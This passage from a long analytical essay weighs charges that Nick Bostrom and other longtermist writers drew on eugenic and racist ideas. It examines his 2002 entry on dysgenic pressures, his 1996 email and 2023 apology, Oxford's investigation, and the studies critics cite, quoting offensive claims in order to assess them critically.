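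The defenders are right that the entry recommends no policy, and Bostrom opposed the old eugenic policies in other writing. Torres quotes a transhumanist FAQ, written mostly by Bostrom, that condemns the coercion in twentieth-century eugenics programmes and rejects their "racialist and classist assumptions". Torres thinks the movement's behaviour contradicts this. That may be true of some members, but the FAQ is still evidence of what Bostrom was prepared to endorse.

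### Can one discuss the hazard safely?

Critics can answer that the worst policies began with describing dysgenic decline as a hazard. Alexander presents a version of this dispute in *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck* as a dialogue between two invented characters. Beroe defends voluntary measures such as paying talented people to have more children. Adraste replies that Galton also wanted eugenics to be voluntary and scientific, but his followers sterilized people by force anyway. Adraste argues that some ideas are so tempting and so easily abused that people should leave them alone.

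Beroe answers that this would condemn environmentalism too. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, best known for *The Population Bomb*, called for compulsory sterilization in India, where about eight million people were sterilized in two years during the 1970s, many under duress. Alexander warns that the characters do not speak for him, but he agrees with Beroe's final paragraph. In it, Beroe accepts that past atrocities can be a reason to avoid similar actions, but argues that they should rarely restrict speech or belief, because people who cannot discuss an idea cannot correct their mistakes about it.

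Beroe's principle would protect both Bostrom's entry, which discusses a possibility and proposes no action, and his critics, since criticism is one of the ways people correct mistakes. Adraste's warning still has some force. A writer who raises the possibility of dysgenic decline has good reason to mention what governments did the last time they took it seriously, and Bostrom does not mention it in his four paragraphs.

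### What the dismissal leaves in place

Bostrom's reasons for setting the worry aside are all consistent with his opening suggestion that advanced society may depend on having enough talented people. Rising IQ scores suggest that the supply of talent is not shrinking, evolution is too slow for it to run out soon, and genetic engineering offers a way to increase it. The last reason even depends on part of the original worry, because genetic engineering could help only if genes affect the relevant abilities.

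A society that uses nuclear reactors needs people who understand them, and one can accept this premise without believing anything about heredity. It becomes the eugenicists' premise when one adds that the supply of such people depends on who has children. Bostrom adds this as a possibility, works out where it might lead, and then explains why it will not matter. He uses the structure of a eugenic argument without accepting its alarming conclusion. Defenders who reply only that he dismissed the worry do not address his use of that structure.

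Alexander makes a firmer claim than Bostrom. In *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, under the heading "Dysgenics Is Real But Pretty Slow", he argues that educated people have fewer children and at any given time have higher genetic intelligence on average, so the population's genetic intelligence must be falling. He says that those who deny this have "no good refutation for the common sense argument". He estimates the decline at about 0.3 IQ points per decade, which would lower the American average to 97.5 by 2100 on today's scale.

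Alexander presents the figure as a measurement from Iceland, but it is the Icelandic team's extrapolation, about eight times what their measured score implied. The common-sense argument is also weaker than he suggests. It depends on people with higher ability having fewer children, and the Norwegian data show the reverse among men. He is right that the Icelandic evidence points towards a decline there, but it is unclear how far that result applies to the United States.

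Alexander still does not expect a catastrophe, although he thinks societies are probably very sensitive to small changes in average IQ. His main reason is close to Bostrom's. He expects AI, or failing that genetic engineering, to transform the world before 2100, and puts the chance of neither happening at 5 to 10 percent. Torres's comparison of the two is therefore reasonable, except that Alexander asserts a trend Bostrom only called possible. Torres also reports Alexander's conclusion that the trend will probably not be "apocalyptic", and so represents his view more fully than Bostrom's.

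### What Bostrom later said about selecting embryos

Bostrom returned to parental choice in a 2014 paper with Carl Shulman on embryo selection for cognitive enhancement. They considered couples who use in vitro fertilization, in which a clinic creates several embryos and implants one. If geneticists could predict intelligence from DNA, these couples could choose the embryo with the highest predicted score.

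Shulman and Bostrom assumed that predicted IQ would vary among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 points. This requires a very good genetic predictor. The gain is proportional to the square root of the variance the predictor captures, so a predictor that captured a tenth as much would yield only 11.5 ÷ √10 ≈ 3.6 points.

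Torres cites the paper for a much larger gain, of up to 130 points. That figure depends on a further technology, in which a laboratory would grow eggs and sperm from the stem cells of the best embryos, combine them into new embryos and select again, for ten rounds. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over the next fifty years, while eggs and sperm made from stem cells could allow very large changes. Torres mentions the ten rounds and the stem cells, so the figure is not misleading in itself, but it is at the far end of what Shulman and Bostrom considered.

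The paper is stronger evidence for critics than the 2002 entry is. Bostrom and Shulman start from the premise that human ability matters for national outcomes and scientific progress, a milder version of the idea that civilization depends on talented people. They also examine the technology's effects on society as a whole. Parents would still make the choice, so by Sear's definition using the technology would be eugenics only if someone promoted it to improve the population. Estimating a technology's effects on a population is different from recommending it for those effects, though an interest in national benefits makes the difference smaller.

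In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that a large-scale eugenics programme based on selective breeding would face "major political and moral hurdles" and would take many generations to have much effect. He adds that biotechnology would make it pointless long before then. His objection is largely practical, as was his 2002 dismissal of dysgenic pressures.

In Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics*, Torres argues that the move from breeding to parental choice changes little, writing that the old and new eugenics "are really not so different in practice". Biopolitical Times' *The transhumanist philosopher, Silicon Valley money, and lab-made gametes* similarly describes transhumanism, longtermism and effective altruism as having strong links to eugenics. Critics who expect similar results have to show how a new choice for parents would turn into compulsion. Their stronger point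 is that both practices treat intelligence as something a society should want more of.

### Did later writers take the assumption over?

Belfield concedes that many criticisms of Bostrom "strike true" but argues that later longtermists have rebuilt the case without his more unusual commitments. One example is the "Long Reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would decide what to do with its future. Its supporters want to put off transhumanist enhancement until after that period, when humanity could decide against it.

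Torres cites *What We Owe the Future*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, as evidence that the interest in talent survived. MacAskill suggests that cloning scientists with Einstein's research abilities, or engineering people to be better at research, could make up for a smaller population and keep technology advancing. This assumes that progress depends on the supply of gifted researchers. But MacAskill is worried that there will be too few people, and that concern does not depend on the eugenicists' worry that the wrong people were having children.

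Some of Torres's other examples are weaker. In 2019 Yudkowsky tweeted that IQ scores seemed to be falling in Norway and that this alarmed him. He added that the fall appeared within families and so could not come from immigration or "dysgenic reproduction", the same reasoning Bratsberg and Rogeberg used. Torres cites the tweet as a sign of eugenic attitudes, but Yudkowsky was rejecting the dysgenic explanation, though the tweet does show he knew the concept. A better example is his 2012 answer to someone who challenged him to design a eugenics programme. He proposed taxes and cash bonuses based on how much each child was likely to cost or benefit society. Torres accepts that this was a fictional exercise, but it suggests Yudkowsky was comfortable with the subject.

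Defenders can also overstate their case. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* calls the claim that effective altruism came out of eugenics "completely wrong", because the movement goes back to MacAskill and Ord, but this does not show where the two founders got their ideas.

*Whose Safety?*, published in November 2026, repeats the broader conclusion that the TESCREAL ideologies rely on the first eugenicists' conceptions of IQ and intelligence. To support this with Bostrom's entry, a critic would need to find later researchers who cited it or who argued independently that differences in fertility threatened civilization. The closest examples Torres gives are Bostrom and Sandberg's sentence, which only notes a correlation between IQ and fertility, and the blog post by Alexander, who expects technology to overtake the decline.

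## The 1996 email, the 2023 apology and what they add to the charge

Bostrom's entry on dysgenic pressures never mentions race. Critics who read it racially rely largely on an email he wrote six years earlier, as a 23-year-old graduate student at the London School of Economics. The email became public in January 2023, together with an apology that caused a second argument.

### The email and how it came out

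Bostrom sent the email in 1996 to the Extropians list, a mailing list for transhumanists, during a discussion of offensive ways of communicating. The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing ‘Disgusting’ N-Word Mass Email* quotes him as saying he had always liked an "uncompromisingly objective" way of thinking and speaking. He wrote that the more repugnant a formulation was, the more it appealed to him, as long as it was correct. His example was a sentence calling Black people "more stupid than whites", which he said he liked and thought true.

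He then explained that he did not dislike Black people or think it fair to treat them badly. From what he had read, he thought they probably had a lower average IQ than humanity in general, and he thought IQ was closely related to what people mean by "smart" and "stupid". He added that he might be wrong about the facts. He wrote that most people would take the sentence as an expression of hatred, and he illustrated this with a racial slur. Gault and Pearson report that he also thought it laudable to get people used to the offensiveness of truth, but warned that anyone who tried might suffer "some personal damage".

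The email gives no cause for the supposed difference. Torres nevertheless writes in Truthdig that Bostrom expressed "exactly the view" of Charles Murray, which Torres describes as the belief that Black people are less intelligent for genetic reasons. That claim goes beyond the published extract, bad as the extract is, because someone could believe that average scores differ and attribute the whole difference to poverty and schooling.

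Bostrom says he apologized within 24 hours of sending the email. Torres came across it in 2022 and wrote to everyone in the thread to ask whether it was genuine. One of them confirmed that it was. Torres also asked Anders Sandberg, who thought it was probably authentic and then apparently warned Bostrom. Bostrom published the extract himself with an apology dated 9 January 2023, and Sandberg linked to it on Twitter on 11 January.

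In their first report, Gault and Pearson connected the email to the entry on dysgenic pressures. They mentioned two of Bostrom's reasons for doubting the scenario, but not his point that evolution is slow. Torres had originally meant to use the email only as background to Bostrom's later writing. In an essay that followed on 23 January, Torres wrote that a single statement should not define anyone's career.

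### What Bostrom took back

Bostrom begins *Apology for an Old Email* by saying that somebody has been searching the list's archives for embarrassing material and that he fears "smear campaigns". After quoting part of the email, he completely repudiates it, calls his use of the slur repulsive and apologizes unreservedly. Most of the rest covers his current views on inequality, genetics and eugenics.

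Bostrom emphatically repudiates the email but does not say which of its claims he now thinks false. He writes that it "does not accurately represent my views, then or now", which is hard to reconcile with his calling the sentence true in 1996. He may mean that he never held the hatred most people would hear in the sentence, but he had already said that in the email. On this reading, he could repudiate the email and still believe what he wrote in it about average IQ. The Daily Beast noted that he did not explicitly apologize for the substance of his comments on IQ.

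In the apology, Bostrom says that unequal access to education, nutrients and basic health care sometimes leads to disparities in "skills and cognitive capacity". He calls this a moral travesty and lists charities working against it that he has given money to. The 1996 email contained neither the explanation nor the judgement. Bostrom then asks in the apology whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, says this is not his area of expertise and leaves the question to people with more relevant knowledge. No good evidence supports a genetic explanation of the gaps in average test scores between racial groups, as Torres says in Truthdig and as an American Psychological Association task force had already reported in 1996.

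Bostrom raised the genetic question himself and then deferred to experts, which is usually sensible, but he was apologizing for an email in which he had not deferred to them. He could have said that he no longer believed the claim about average IQ, or that he still believed it but thought the causes were social. He said neither, so readers had to infer his view from what he left out. Torres finds it "difficult to avoid the conclusion" that he still believes white people are more intelligent. That conclusion is avoidable, since he might simply be unsure, but he gave his critics good reason to ask what he believes.

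Bostrom asks himself whether he supports eugenics and answers, "No, not as the term is commonly understood." He says that some of the last century's worst atrocities were carried out in its name. He adds that bioethicists sometimes use the word much more broadly, to include giving IVF patients access to genetic screening, and that he favours "wide parental choice" in such matters, including some enhancements. According to *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*, a Guardian news report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, fellow academics found the answer evasive. The answer was an odd thing to include in an apology for a racist email, but it makes his position fairly clear. He accepts much of what supporters call liberal eugenics and rejects the coercive kind.

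By the time of the apology, Torres was already preparing a series of articles on longtermism and eugenics, and suggests in a note to the essay that Bostrom was responding to that. If so, part of the apology was a reply to accusations that nobody had yet published. This would explain why the apology turned to eugenics, but it would also support the complaint that Bostrom was thinking more about his critics than about the people he had insulted.

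Torres thinks a good apology should show an understanding of the wrong, real remorse and some practical step towards putting things right, and that Bostrom's fell far short. Torres also objects to a line Bostrom then added to his website, comparing distractions from important matters to "a swarm of bloodthirsty mosquitos". Bostrom did not say whom he meant, but given the timing, he probably meant his critics.

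### The argument among effective altruists

Sandberg defended Bostrom on Twitter, saying the email did not reflect the views or behaviour of the man he had known for 25 years. He also said the email had become "significantly more offensive" as the culture changed. People who had been students in the 1990s replied that it would have been shocking then too. The email supports them, because Bostrom predicted in it that most people would think him a racist.

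The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words" in a one-paragraph statement on 12 January (Hashim, 2023, *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email*). The Centre began by saying that effective altruism rests on the belief that "all people count equally". Habryka, a forum user, objected that this was not a core belief of the movement, since some common methods of measuring health benefits give more weight to the young than to the old. Others answered that the sentence plainly meant that one person's wellbeing matters as much as another's. A leader of the Centre later explained that the statement had begun as a quotation for journalists and that posting it on the forum had been a mistake. The leader added that the Centre had not meant to imply that Bostrom thought people counted unequally.

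Members of the movement also disagreed about the apology. The EA Forum's *Bostrom apology* page lists a personal response by Habiba Banu with a score of 231. Banu thought the email was as offensive in the 1990s as it is now. Banu also found the apology defensive, because Bostrom dwelt on the email's age, on what other people had written to the list and on his fear of being smeared. Banu objected that Bostrom had discussed race and intelligence without regard for the topic's history, which includes about 60,000 sterilizations under American eugenics programmes, but did not want to forbid all discussion of it.

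In a post that scored 151, a pseudonymous member, titotal, argued that readers should judge an apology by how well it apologizes, not by whether each sentence is accurate. By titotal's count, Bostrom spent one of nine paragraphs apologizing and five on his current views about race, intelligence, genetics and eugenics. The email had not mentioned genetic differences or eugenics. titotal thought Bostrom had raised both subjects himself and so filled the forum and other sites with arguments about race science.

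Some people defended the apology for the ambiguity that others condemned. A Black member from Nigeria, living in Britain, was relieved that Bostrom had not given up his "epistemic integrity" by professing more acceptable opinions that he did not hold. This member and Torres both assume that Bostrom had not changed his mind about the facts, but they disagree about whether it was to his credit to let this show. Another member asked whether one man's integrity was worth the hurt to Black members and the damage to the movement's work.

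An anonymous defender agreed that the email was needlessly offensive and that the apology should have shown more empathy, but opposed punishing Bostrom. The defender pointed out that in 1996, the year of the email, an American Psychological Association task force reported a gap of about 15 points between the average IQ scores of Black and white Americans. That is a fair point about test scores, but the task force was describing only one country and said that nobody knew the cause of the gap. Its report did not justify a claim about Black people everywhere or the use of the word "stupid".

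### Oxford's finding and the end of the institute

In January 2023, Oxford told The Daily Beast that it was investigating and that it condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible". *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a chapter on Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, says the university suspended Bostrom and barred him from contacting his colleagues. In March, the title of a post linked from the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom’s email* called for him to step down as director.

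On 10 August the investigators told Bostrom that they did not consider him "to be a racist" or to hold racist views, and that they thought his apology sincere. This deserves some weight, because they had seven months and could question him. But Bostrom has added only a short extract from their finding to his apology, and it contains no reasons. The extract covers his character and sincerity, but not whether he still believed the claim about IQ or whether eugenic ideas had influenced his work.

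The university closed the institute on 16 April 2024. Twelve days later, The Guardian published *‘Eugenics on steroids’* (Anthony, 2024), an article on the institute's history that takes its title from a phrase of Torres's. Anthony wrote that Bostrom had "conspicuously failed to withdraw" his central claim about race and intelligence, and that the episode had left a stain on the institute. The article also quotes the sentences on fertility from the 2002 paper, again without Bostrom's reasons for setting the worry aside.

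Torres told the newspaper that, as Torres understood it, the email had been "the last straw" for the philosophy department. The email cannot have started the trouble, since the faculty had already frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, but it may have made a rescue harder. A former staff member told Ough that the controversy had damaged the institute's reputation. Bostrom told Ough in 2024 that he had asked the university whether the email had anything to do with the closure. By his account, which Oxford has not contradicted, the university said no and blamed a lack of capacity to manage the institute.

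Bostrom's other remarks from that year are also about the institute and don't clarify what he had left vague in the apology. He called the closure "death by bureaucracy", according to *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher* (2024). He also blamed "administrative headwinds" and a "pressure to conform", according to Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*.

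### Is the 2002 entry about race?

Torres's racial reading of the entry depends on the words "in some places", which Bostrom used to qualify the link between achievement and fertility. Torres points out that white people at the time tended to have fewer children than other groups, both in the United States and worldwide. Someone who believed what Bostrom wrote in his 1996 email could infer that link from these birth rates. The reading is therefore possible, and the email makes it more plausible.

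The phrase "in some places" also has a more ordinary meaning. Psychologists had been reporting since the 1920s that children with lower test scores came from larger families in England and the United States. An author who knew of such results might well use the phrase because researchers had studied only some countries. It also fits a worldwide racial comparison rather badly, since a difference in birth rates between continents is not a correlation within any one place. Nothing else in the entry supports the racial reading either. Bostrom writes about the species as a whole, and his reasons for dismissing the worry do not distinguish between groups.

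Torres offers a later chapter by Bostrom and Sandberg, which cites a study containing racial comparisons. A text from around 2002 in which Bostrom connected race with fertility would settle the matter in Torres's favour, but Torres does not offer one.

### The chapter with Sandberg

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) wrote this chapter, *The Wisdom of Nature*, for a collection on human enhancement. The institute's website lists it as Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), and Torres dates it to 2017, perhaps from a reprint. Bostrom repeated the correlation six or seven years after the 2002 paper, not the fifteen that Torres's date implies.

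The chapter is about when people can safely try to improve on evolution. Bostrom and Sandberg ask why, if some change to the human body would be an improvement, we have not already evolved that way. They answer that conditions may have changed since our ancestors' time, that evolution may have been unable to make the change, or that people may want something evolution does not favor, which they call "value discordance". Their example of the last is contraception, which many people value although it reduces the number of their descendants.

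The sentence Torres quotes comes from a footnote to a passage on why intelligence is more useful now than it was to hunter-gatherers. Bostrom and Sandberg note that IQ correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies and add that this "might be an example of value discordance", meaning that people value intelligence even where it does not lead to more children. They do not mention race. The footnote is a weak answer to their own challenge, because a pattern from a few recent generations cannot explain a brain that evolved over hundreds of thousands of years.

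Another footnote is closer to the 2002 entry. In it, Bostrom and Sandberg joke that evolution may "have the last laugh" by producing people who directly desire as many children as possible. This is more or less *homo philoprogenitus* again, but the footnote describes the spread of a wish for children and doesn't mention intelligence.

The study Torres objects to is Van Court and Bean's *Intelligence and Fertility in the United States* (1985). They compared how 6,021 Americans scored on a ten-question vocabulary test, given in national surveys between 1974 and 1982, with how many children they had. They also reported that Black respondents scored 0.70 standard deviations below white respondents on average, and wrote in their summary that earlier studies had missed the negative correlation between intelligence and fertility partly because they left out nonwhite people. Torres quotes these passages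 to show what Bostrom and Sandberg were relying on.

The correlation does not depend on the racial comparison, however. Van Court and Bean repeated the analysis with white respondents only and called the overall effect of leaving the others out "negligible". Torres quotes their remark that nonwhite people had more children and lower scores, but not the rest of the sentence, which says that they made up only 11 percent of the sample. These are the correlations for five of the fifteen age groups:

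| Born | All respondents | White respondents only |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–1904 | −0.23 | −0.23 |
| 1915–1919 | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| 1925–1929 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| 1930–1934 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| 1945–1949 | −0.24 | −0.24 |

Race makes a noticeable difference only for people born between 1925 and 1934, who had their children during the baby boom. The summary mentions race because earlier researchers had mostly studied that generation. Even the strongest correlation in the table is modest. In the group where it occurs, test scores account for about 6 percent of the variation in family size (0.24² ≈ 0.06), and many people in that group had not finished having children.

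A reader can fairly criticize Bostrom and Sandberg for relying on old studies, but their citation does not show that they had race in mind, because the correlation they took from this study appears among white Americans alone. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the chapter, came out two years before the email became public. In the corresponding passage they still say that modern life rewards cognitive ability, but they omit the note on IQ and fertility.

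### One author and a field

The email is strong evidence that Bostrom, at 23, believed a demeaning claim about Black people based on some reading, and that he enjoyed putting it offensively. It is weaker evidence of what he believed in 2002, and his apology doesn't make clear what he now thinks of the claim. Critics need evidence about other people to support a charge against existential-risk studies as a field.

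Torres gives two examples of other Extropians making similar remarks. One member of the Extropians list wrote that he would most like to see "the separation of the white and black races". In 1997, a group of Extropians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave new students a pamphlet saying that the average woman and the average minority student there were less intelligent than their classmates. Torres also notes that some members of the list objected to Bostrom's email and to the call for separation. But this was a transhumanist circle in the 1990s, years before existential risk became an academic subject.

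Torres's more recent examples involve people closer to the field. Sandberg and the philosopher Julian Savulescu used figures from *The Bell Curve*, the 1994 book Murray wrote with Richard Herrnstein, in a chapter linking IQ to poverty and crime. In a leaked email, Scott Alexander called "human biodiversity", the view that groups differ genetically in traits such as intelligence, "probably partially correct". The email is better evidence of a belief about race than the chapter is, because someone can cite figures on IQ and poverty without holding any view on racial differences. Torres concludes that influential members of the movement express, promote or at least tolerate such views, but accepts that not everyone shares them.

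The response to Bostrom's apology involved many more people and offers evidence on both sides. Banu's criticism scored higher than a post defending Bostrom, which scored 156. But Habryka's objection to the Centre's condemnation scored 177, and one commenter, in *do better please*, wrote that the forum's reaction had shaken their faith in effective altruism more than the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's main donors. These scores are a poor guide to what members believe about race. Habryka was objecting to how the Centre described the movement's principles, and people could vote for his post while finding the email as repellent as Banu did.
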